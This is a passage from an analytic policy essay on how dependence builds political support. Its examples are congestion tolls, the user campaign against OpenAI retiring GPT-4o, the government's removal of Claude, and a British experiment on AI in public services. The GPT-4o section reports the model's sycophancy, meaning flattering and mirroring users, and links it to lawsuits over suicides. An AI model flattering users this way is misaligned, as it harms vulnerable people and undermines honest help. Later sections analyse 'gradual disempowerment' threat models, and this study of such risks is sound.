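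Faster journeys explain part of the change. Hårsman and Quigley (2010), in *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*, compared each precinct's referendum results with how much time its commuters had saved and how much more they paid. Both party politics and this balance of time and money influenced the vote. Eliasson and Jonsson (2011), in *The unexpected "yes"*, surveyed residents after the charge had returned. They found that people with fewer cars and good transit nearby were more likely to support the charge, as were people who believed it worked and people who cared about the environment. But supporters may simply be more willing to believe that it works.

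People may also favor whatever arrangement already exists. In a 2016 study, Maria Börjesson, Eliasson and Carl Hamilton attributed much of a similar change in Gothenburg to this tendency. Opinion improved after Gothenburg introduced its charge in 2013, but 57 percent of voters still rejected it in an advisory referendum in 2014. The city kept the charge because the revenue was already committed to a package of transport projects that included a rail tunnel.

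The center-right parties that won Sweden's 2006 national election had campaigned against Stockholm's congestion charge, but they kept it and directed the revenue to new roads.

Edinburgh voted on congestion charging before any charge began, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*. The group campaigns for cleaner transport and takes the contrast with Stockholm's vote, held after a trial, as proof that a trial changes minds. The cities had different traffic and different proposals, so the comparison can't prove that, but it is consistent with the drop in support in Stockholm before its trial.

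### New York's toll

New York's legislature approved a congestion charge for Manhattan in 2019. Governor Kathy Hochul stopped it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start at $15. She later revived it at $9, which most cars have paid each day since January 5, 2025, to enter the area south of 60th Street at peak hours. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes how she went from pausing the program to becoming its most visible defender.

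Siena College, in upstate New York, conducted all the polls below. The later statewide figures come from the Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025). The rest come from the transport news site Streetsblog, including Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025), its 2025 report on city voters and its 2024 report on the August poll.

| Date | State voters for the toll | State voters against | City voters for | City voters against |
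|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, during the pause | 22% | 59% | 29% | 62% |
| December 2024, just before the start | 29% | 51% | 32% | 56% |
| March 2025 | 33% | 40% | 42% | 35% |
| May 2025 | 39% | 41% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 37% | 44% | More for than against | – |

This looks like Stockholm, at least in the city, but Siena changed its question. In August 2024 it asked whether Hochul should stop the toll for good or start it at once. From March 2025 it described Hochul's case for keeping the toll and President Trump's case for ending it, and asked which voters preferred. Mentioning Trump may have pushed some Democrats toward the toll. Partnership for New York City's *NY Voters Say Congestion Pricing Has Led to Faster Commutes* (2025) reports a poll from the toll's first month in which wording clearly mattered. In that poll, 59 percent of voters wanted Trump to let the toll continue,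 but only 27 percent supported it. Evidently, many people who would not have introduced the toll were willing to keep it. As late as June, suburban voters wanted the toll ended by 58 to 29 percent.

The MTA, the state transit agency that runs New York's toll and receives the money, counted about 73,000 fewer vehicles a day entering the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 percent (*Less Traffic, Better Transit*, 2026). It also found that weekday speeds inside the zone rose by 4 percent from the year before. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimates a larger gain of 11 percent, using Google Maps data to compare New York with other large cities and estimate what speeds would have been without the toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that entries had fallen further since the first year, but a city measure based on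 yellow taxis showed slower traffic. The effect on air quality is also disputed. The MTA cites a Cornell study that found a 22 percent drop in fine particle pollution in the zone, while Cook and colleagues found little effect.

They also found that speeds rose on roads outside the zone. Because many more trips take place there, drivers who never pay the toll receive most of the total benefit to motorists. These drivers are unlikely to become a strong constituency for the toll, because each saves very little time and few would connect a slightly faster trip in New Jersey with a toll in Manhattan.

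### The federal attempt to end the toll

The Trump administration withdrew federal approval of New York City's congestion toll in February 2025. The MTA sued and kept the toll cameras running. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman, a Trump appointee, ruled that the Transportation Department had no authority to rescind the approval, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government* (2026). News 12 adds that he left room for later attempts. In July an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' request to pause the toll, as Uebelacker (2026) reports in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*.

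The administration had appealed in June. Its lawyers argue that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in a different court, and that in any case an agency may reconsider its own approvals (Colon 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). New York's agencies answered that the federal government can't abandon a cooperative agreement without justification (Law360, *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*). On November 18, the Federal Highway Administration offered $100 million to help other large cities manage traffic, and listed congestion pricing among the permitted uses. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reports that the department did not explain the change. The grants can also pay for toll lanes and commuter buses, so the reversal may be smaller than the MTA's chairman, Janno Lieber, suggested when he called it a "remarkable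 about-face."

In June 2025, more state voters wanted to end the toll than keep it, so public support can't be the main reason it survived. The toll had a signed federal agreement, a court willing to enforce it, and a transit agency that had already borrowed against the revenue. It raised over $550 million in its first year and is meant to support $15 billion of transit projects. A government that ended it would have to cancel those projects or pay for them another way. Lieber thinks the long federal review before the toll began helped the MTA defend it in court. But the delay had also given Hochul time to change her mind, which nearly stopped the toll.

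Neither city shows that a charge can undo physical dependence on the car. Most households in Manhattan own no car, and commuters can take the subway. Even so, by the MTA's count, nearly nine out of ten vehicles still came in the first year. The federal grants are open to cities of more than a million people, including Houston and Phoenix, where most residents have no comparable way to get to work. A driver there who could not switch to a train would have to pay the toll or change jobs, and might take much longer than people in Stockholm to see the toll's benefits.

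## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the users who resisted it

Americans took decades to build their lives around the car, but some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, became attached to one of its AI models, GPT-4o, in little over a year. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in 2024. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it within days. Users protested again when OpenAI removed it in February 2026, but the company did not bring it back.

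### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and made it the default for all logged-in users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the older models disappeared from users' accounts with no transition period. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and to "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users could select it again. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

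Users on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back. On August 15 OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved. In September OpenAI postponed retiring an older voice mode after similar complaints.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Business customers could keep using it in custom chatbots until April 3, and software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, which connects outside programs to a model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users described the model as more than computer code and that a few were using the API to build replacements.

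Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1 percent of users who chose GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people. That percentage understates the model's popularity among paying users, because only they could choose it and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users.

A petition to keep the model had just over 13,000 signatures on February 2 (PiunikaWeb, 2026) and 21,900 by mid-month (Government Technology, *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, 2026). That is many for a product being withdrawn, but very few compared with the more than 700 million people who used the service weekly in September 2025.

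### OpenAI's reasons and the model's agreeableness

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI removed GPT-4o the first time to make the product simpler, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. In 2026 OpenAI said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, its newer models had improved in the ways GPT-4o's users had asked for, and retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used.

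The announcement did not mention harm to users. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, that OpenAI officials had found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain. The main concern was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company withdrew a GPT-4o update for this reason in April 2025, but the Journal reports that the model remained sycophantic. The sycophancy may have come partly from its training, which used millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred.

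Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. OpenAI said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. But some of GPT-4o's defenders believed it had saved their lives. One, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of suicide.

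According to the Journal, GPT-4o's tendency to mirror and encourage its users explains both their devotion to it and its danger to them. This makes them an unusual beneficiary constituency. Their attachment to a flattering chatbot might be a sign that it is bad for them, which isn't true of pensioners' attachment to their pensions.

Campaigners said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted conversations, five times each, with GPT-4o and two later models. An AI system scored the 2,100 replies. The models' average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o's score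 for recognizing the crisis was only 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

These results are stronger evidence for OpenAI's safety concerns than against the users' claims. Paying users had moved to GPT-5.2, not GPT-5-mini, and the scores were so close to the maximum that a difference would be hard to detect. A scripted conversation also can't reproduce the familiarity of a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for a year.

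### Attachment, practical dependence and rights

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. They coded about 13 percent as showing practical dependence, such as running a creative business that relied on the model, and 27 percent as showing emotional attachment. About 6 percent showed both. Most posts fit none of the study's ten codes. Of the 611 that fit at least one, two-thirds expressed attachment.

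Lai also searched the posts for words about losing a choice and words about users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also mentioned rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced," the share was 51.6 percent, but there were only 31 such posts. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but people who write that a company "forced" a change on them may already be more inclined to talk about rights.

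Few of these posts discussed moving to another company's chatbot. Some users had named their chatbot and thought of it as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is a form of lock-in, although these users had invested in a relationship rather than a house or a lease. It left them with little to do except pressure OpenAI.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. The table groups these posts by main subject.

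| Main subject | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Collective action, such as petitions | 10.9% |
| User rights and the governance of AI | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Changes to how the model behaved | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI managed the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear main subject | 22.8% |

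About 40 percent of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29 percent cited users' rights, and 11 percent cited help with particular tasks. The figures are provisional because Wu has checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts but has not yet checked the coding of subjects or demands. Still, both Lai and Wu found more talk of attachment than of practical dependence.

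Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from August 8 and 9, 2025, and found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. The English posts more often contained jokes, insults or criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to a stronger sense of interdependence in Japanese culture. But the study used whatever posts a keyword search returned, and its coding rules put ambiguous cases in the more emotional category. Ambiguous emotional tone was more common in the Japanese posts, so that rule may have widened the gap.

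Naito concludes that users' attachment to an AI system shortens the time companies and regulators have to change it without provoking serious resistance. The posts are weak evidence for this because users were reacting to a company's decision, and Naito did not ask anyone about regulation. OpenAI also managed to retire the model six months later, when its remaining users were, if anything, more attached to it. Naito's advice to let old and new models overlap for a while looks sounder.

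### Activists and ordinary users

These percentages don't measure how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, about four posts each, and Wu's from 6,270 accounts, nearly ten each, so very active campaigners are counted many times. A search for #keep4o mostly finds people who want to keep the model, because users who disliked it, or never noticed its removal, had no reason to use the hashtag. The search also misses people who were upset but told nobody.

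*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) uses a broader sample of 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their products. It found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery with its successor, GPT-5.1, in November 2025. But the negative share of posts about OpenAI had been rising for years, from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025, so some of the anger in August may have had little to do with GPT-4o. People who post about chatbots on Reddit are also not typical users. A better study would draw a random sample of users before a retirement and interview the same people afterward.

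### Why the first removal failed and the second succeeded

A stronger campaign can't explain the first result, because posting under #keep4o peaked around the second removal, which OpenAI did not reverse. The hashtag was new in August 2025, so it probably missed much of the early anger. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a single Reddit complaint that received 10,000 upvotes. Even so, the campaign was better organized the second time, and several other things had changed:

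| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Who lost the model | Everyone who used it in ChatGPT | Paying users who still selected it |
| Main substitute | GPT-5, which many found cold | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
| Use of GPT-4o | The default until that day | 0.1 percent of users a day |
| Legal pressure | Growing concern about delusions | 13 consolidated lawsuits |

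The notice was only two weeks, and campaigners did not accept that it kept Altman's promise. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust." Altman had also said in October 2025 that the model would stay available to paying adults, at least for the time being. Still, the notice gave people time to save their work and try something else.

The number of users probably mattered more. In August 2025 OpenAI could not know how many customers it would lose by removing a model that everyone had been using. By February it knew roughly who still used it. If all 100,000 people in Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate paid $20 a month and canceled, OpenAI would lose about $24 million a year, but it would no longer have to maintain a model at the center of several lawsuits. Two removals are too few to measure how much each change contributed.

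OpenAI's choices had helped reduce the number. It restored the model only for paying users, which separated them from everyone on the free plan, much as governments divide recipients by exempting some from a cut. The new settings for warmth were a kind of compensation. From September 2025, OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to other models even when a user had selected GPT-4o, so the model stayed available but became less useful to the people most attached to it. OpenAI said the rerouting was for safety, and there is no evidence that it planned this sequence of changes to weaken the campaign.

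A company can also reverse itself much more easily than a legislature can. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in days because it had kept the model running for developers and needed no vote. The lack of a vote also meant that users had no veto point to protect them in February. They could complain or cancel, but no representative could block the decision for them.

The protests may have led OpenAI to give later users more notice. In May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for another model, o3.

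### What the campaigners wanted

The August protest shows how quickly attachment to an AI service can mobilize people, even without an established organization like AARP behind them. It is much weaker evidence of self-reinforcing feedback in politics, because the users were defending a product against its maker rather than a law against a government. The thermostat model would also predict resistance to a removal, and nobody measured whether people who had never used GPT-4o wanted it back.

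Wanting to keep one model is also different from wanting AI to make more decisions. A person could love GPT-4o and still object to an AI system deciding who gets a loan. Of the 27,560 posts in which Wu found an explicit demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42 percent for access to GPT-4o, and 20 percent for users to have more control over which model they got. Wu had no category for demands to give AI more authority. Some users did rely on the model for help with decisions, but Wu grouped this with help in work, study and creative projects. Dependence of this kind might still build support for delegating more to AI, but users were not asked about this in any of these studies.

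Some users wanted OpenAI to release the model itself, which was the demand closest to entrenchment. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition from February 1, asked for this along with affordable access and a simple interface for people who can't write code. Only 3.5 percent of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use of the model. If OpenAI had released it, people could have run their own copies, and neither the company nor a regulator could have recalled them all, even if the lawsuits had proved the model dangerous.

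## Whether dependence on AI services would build support for further delegation

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted to keep something they already had. A more serious possibility is that people who depend on AI will support giving it more decisions, until governments can no longer take those decisions back. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, but some evidence now exists about parts of it, including an experiment in Britain and an attempt to remove one company's AI from the American government.

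### The argument and its steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems do the work and generate the tax revenue, they need people less, and people lose influence even if no AI system seizes power. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

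In their account, a firm that insists on human decisions may lose to faster rivals, and a state that does so may fall behind other states. Individuals get patience and affection from AI that other people can't always give. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the skills to do it, which makes that outcome more likely. Companies that profit from AI can then use the money to influence laws and public opinion in its favor.

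In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later wanted to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Most of the obstacles he lists are technical, such as computer chips that nobody can track, but the political ones include society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies. Based on his own judgment, he rates the dependence "difficult" to reverse and the influence "reversible."

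Dependence builds support for more delegation only if four things happen in order: people come to rely on a service, their reliance makes withdrawing it harmful, those who would be harmed organize, and they ask for AI to decide more than it does now. The GPT-4o campaign suggests that people can fight to keep a service without wanting AI to make more decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the last two steps, because competition could push people out of decisions without anyone campaigning for it. A lack of organized support for delegation would therefore not refute it. Barnett's argument doesn't depend on the fourth step, since people who only want to keep what they have could still block restraint. But the restraint he proposes would stop companies from training more powerful models while letting people keep using existing ones. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work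 would lose nothing immediately, so dependence on current services may produce less opposition to such a rule than one might expect.

### Removing Claude from federal agencies

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of models, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Defense Department, that had built it into their work (Fortune 2026). On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to a court opinion cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply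 Label* (2026).

Agencies that had barely started using Claude gave it up easily. The Office of Personnel Management stopped almost at once and told FedScoop that it had only begun introducing the tool. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* notes that GPT-4.1 was already outdated, so the department's staff probably got worse answers after the quick switch.

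The military had more to lose. Claude was the first AI model approved for its classified networks, and Air Force Times (2026) reported that staff used it to search large datasets and write software. Some went back to searching them by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers faced losing AI agents they had built to sift data. The software company Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and had to replace the model and rebuild some of the software. The head of one government contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

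The removal was faster than that. In September, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the department finished by early October, missing its original target by more than a month because Claude was built into several systems. Michael said the change had "been great," but he was defending his own department's decision. No public estimate of the total cost exists, and the hours staff lost would be hard to count.

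Some difficulties of replacing an AI model may not appear in any budget. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that people who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, they may look for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Those who had customized their work the most had the most to relearn.

### Who objected

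The people who objected were mostly career technology staff, developers and contractors, and they spoke to reporters anonymously. Some delayed replacing Claude while they finished work that depended on it. One agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. But most staff complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this." Like the pension officials of the 1950s, these users couldn't campaign openly, but they had no outside organization like the American Federation of Labor to do it for them.

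The organized resistance came from the supplier, Anthropic, which sued. In August a federal judge in California found the government's actions "illegal and baseless," according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Bot Mutiny gives the vote as 2 to 1.

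Outside the military, the federal government soon returned to Claude. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, had dropped Anthropic from its main catalog in March. In October, the GSA signed an expanded agreement with Anthropic that gives agencies a 40 percent discount with no minimum purchase. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that federal civilian agencies use Claude about 20 times as much as a year earlier, and that roughly 500 federal, state and local organizations now use it. These are the company's own figures, and the twentyfold increase may partly reflect a small starting base. Agencies may have wanted Claude back, but the California ruling and the discount could also explain its return.

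None of this reduced the government's reliance on AI. The Pentagon moved to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael concluded that it should never again depend on a single one. Having several suppliers makes the department less dependent on each, but it may deepen its dependence on AI in general, because losing one model would no longer interrupt the work and the department could more easily do without a supplier that sets conditions.

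Vincent also found two officials who wanted to delegate more. One had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The other complained that the military's own AI platform could not be connected to an inbox or used to build agents, and said that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. That complaint is at least the start of the argument's fourth step, since someone who has seen what an AI agent can do is asking for permission to use one. But two anonymous officials are too few to show that a constituency exists, and neither asked for AI to have the final say.

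### A British experiment on AI in public services

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to reading that their government has delegated work to AI. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain through an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and kept the 1,198 who passed at least one of two attention checks. Each person read descriptions of three public services, covering tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each service, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random.

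In the first description, people did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In the second, AI did much of it faster, more cheaply and more consistently. The other three repeated those benefits, but each added a problem. In one, officials or judges could no longer do the work without the AI because they had lost the skill. In another, the AI's decisions were hard to challenge, and in the third, nobody could see how it reached them. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7.

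| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, plus dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, plus decisions that are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, plus decisions that nobody can explain | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point (95 percent range 0.40 to 0.62), but it also increased the sense of lost control by 0.36 points (0.24 to 0.48). Reading about dependence reversed the gain in trust and increased the sense of lost control by 1.29 points compared with the all-human version. This increase of 0.89 standard deviations is very large for a few paragraphs of text.

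Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about as much as now. After reading about services run by people, 45.4 percent wanted more, compared with 23 percent after reading about AI's benefits. After reading any of the three versions that described a problem, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted less.

This question measures the relative preference, so the first drop looks like a thermostatic response. People who wanted some AI in government read that the government now had it, and fewer asked for more. If a successful service created its own demand for expansion, the share asking for more should have risen. The second drop needs a different explanation, because the version about dependence starts with the same AI doing the same work. Participants seem to have lowered the amount of AI they wanted after learning how it had affected the people around it, which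 is closer to self-undermining feedback.

The versions about dependence in the tax and welfare offices also mentioned layoffs and systematic errors, so people may not have been reacting to dependence alone. But layoffs can't explain the whole effect, because the bail version mentioned none and still lowered trust by 0.57 points and raised the sense of lost control by 1.20. It described judges who had stopped questioning the AI's risk scores and were losing the ability to do so. It also warned that some scores might be wrong, but mentioned no actual errors.

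People may also infer dependence without anyone pointing it out. In a pretest with 301 other participants, the version that listed only benefits raised agreement that the government "could no longer function effectively without relying on AI systems" by 0.81 points, compared with 1.57 points for the version about dependence.

The experiment's main limitation is that its participants didn't depend on the service they were judging. They reacted to an imaginary service within minutes, and no company or minister answered the criticism. Someone who had spent several years receiving welfare payments in two days instead of six weeks might react very differently to the same warning. The participants were also volunteers from an online panel rather than a random sample of the British public, as Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge.

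### Why it matters when people notice

Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success." A service works well, so the government uses it more widely and lets human expertise disappear, and the public discovers the problem only later. To see why the delay matters, suppose a welfare office needs 100 caseworkers but lays off 20 each year and replaces them with AI. Each remaining caseworker can train one new person a year, who can train others the year after.

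| Years since the AI arrived | Caseworkers left | Time needed to return to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 year |
| 2 | 60 | 1 year |
| 3 | 40 | 2 years |
| 4 | 20 | 3 years |
| 5 | 0 | Impossible without outside trainers |

Each round of cuts saves the office the same amount of money, but the last round does far more damage to its ability to change course. Applicants wouldn't notice, because their payments would keep arriving on time. If voters learn in the second year that the office is becoming dependent, and react as the British participants did, they can stop the cuts while the office still has 60 people who know the job. If they learn only in the fifth year, after the AI has wrongly rejected thousands of applications, they will want less AI just as strongly but won't be able to have it, and the policy will be entrenched despite being unpopular.

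Awareness of dependence restrains delegation only while there is still an alternative. Pierson observed that under lock-in, people stop fighting over options that no longer seem realistic. Similarly, a public that knows its government can't manage without AI might see no point in objecting. The experiment can't test this because it measured how much AI people wanted, not what they would do about it.

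The Pentagon was still at an early stage of dependence in the table. It had used Claude for less than a year when the order came to stop, and staff could go back to Excel because they remembered how to use it. An order to give up every company's AI models after ten years of use would be much harder to carry out.

### Groups that might ask for more

Firms have a stronger reason than individual users to want further delegation, because delegating part of a job can leave the human part as the limit on output. Suppose an insurance clerk spends 50 minutes preparing a claim and 10 minutes on a final review that the law requires. Without the review, she could handle 1.2 claims an hour instead of one, which is hardly enough to justify a lobbying campaign. If the insurer gives the preparation to AI, she can review six claims an hour, and the review becomes the only limit on how many claims the firm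 can process. The firm then has a good reason to ask lawmakers to remove the requirement.

Public agencies could reach the same point by losing staff. In the British vignette about tax decisions that are hard to challenge, officials must still sign every assessment, but there are too few officials to read most of what they approve. An agency in that position might ask to drop the signature requirement, since it no longer protects anyone. It could ask for more staff instead, but on a tight budget it is cheaper to drop the requirement. The vignette is fiction, and the federal agencies that gave up Claude in 2026 had not reached that point.

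Suppliers and investors have money and organization that users lack. Barnett notes that they are building data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and he expects them to lobby against restraint as they already do against regulation. One of his examples is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light national rules over stricter state ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched it in August 2025, with more than $100 million for the 2026 midterms.

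However, the industry's money went to both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Victories in November would be weak evidence of what either side's money achieved, because such groups often back candidates who would have won anyway and run advertisements about other subjects. The winners' votes on AI laws will be better evidence. Barnett's view that company influence is reversible also depends on those votes. If the companies win a federal law that overrides state rules, a later majority would have to get a repeal past the same veto points that have protected much older programs.

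Places that earn money from data centers would fight a rule that emptied them, but they have no particular reason to care whether the computers inside are used to decide welfare claims or recommend films. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and they pay a large share of its property taxes. Even so, in March 2025 its supervisors ended developers' automatic right to build more, so each new project now needs the board's approval.

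Individual users are the largest group, but they want different things from AI and have little reason to act together until someone takes a service away. The campaign for GPT-4o showed that some of them can then organize quickly, although they failed to stop the model's final removal.

### Substitutes, opponents and real benefits

Competition between suppliers weakens the second step of the argument. The Pentagon replaced its main AI model in about seven months, and its officials could choose among several. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors began calling smaller AI companies within weeks of the ban on Anthropic. Suppliers that gain from a rival's loss will not always defend that rival. But having several suppliers protects a government only against dependence on one company. If the government wanted to take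 a decision away from AI altogether, it would need people who could make that decision.

Delegation also creates opponents. Barnett accepts that job losses and misuse could cancel out public support for AI, and laid-off caseworkers or people with wrongly rejected claims would have a strong reason to organize. They might organize more effectively than the beneficiaries, since a lost job is easier to see than a slightly faster service. Their success would depend partly on timing. American neighborhoods stopped many planned highways but almost none that drivers were already using.

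Finally, people may support AI services because the services are good. In the British welfare example, AI cut the wait for a decision from weeks to days, which matters a great deal to someone who can't pay the rent. The public can reasonably want to keep such a service, just as pensioners can reasonably defend their pensions. Wanting to delegate more could also be reasonable if the AI made fewer errors than the officials it replaced. Kulveit and colleagues agree that a state run largely by AI might have less crime and corruption and better public services, but they worry that its citizens could lose the ability to change it if it later stopped serving them. In the welfare office, changing course would require caseworkers who still know how to do the job. Keeping 40 of the 100 would reduce the savings but allow the office to return to a full staff within two years.
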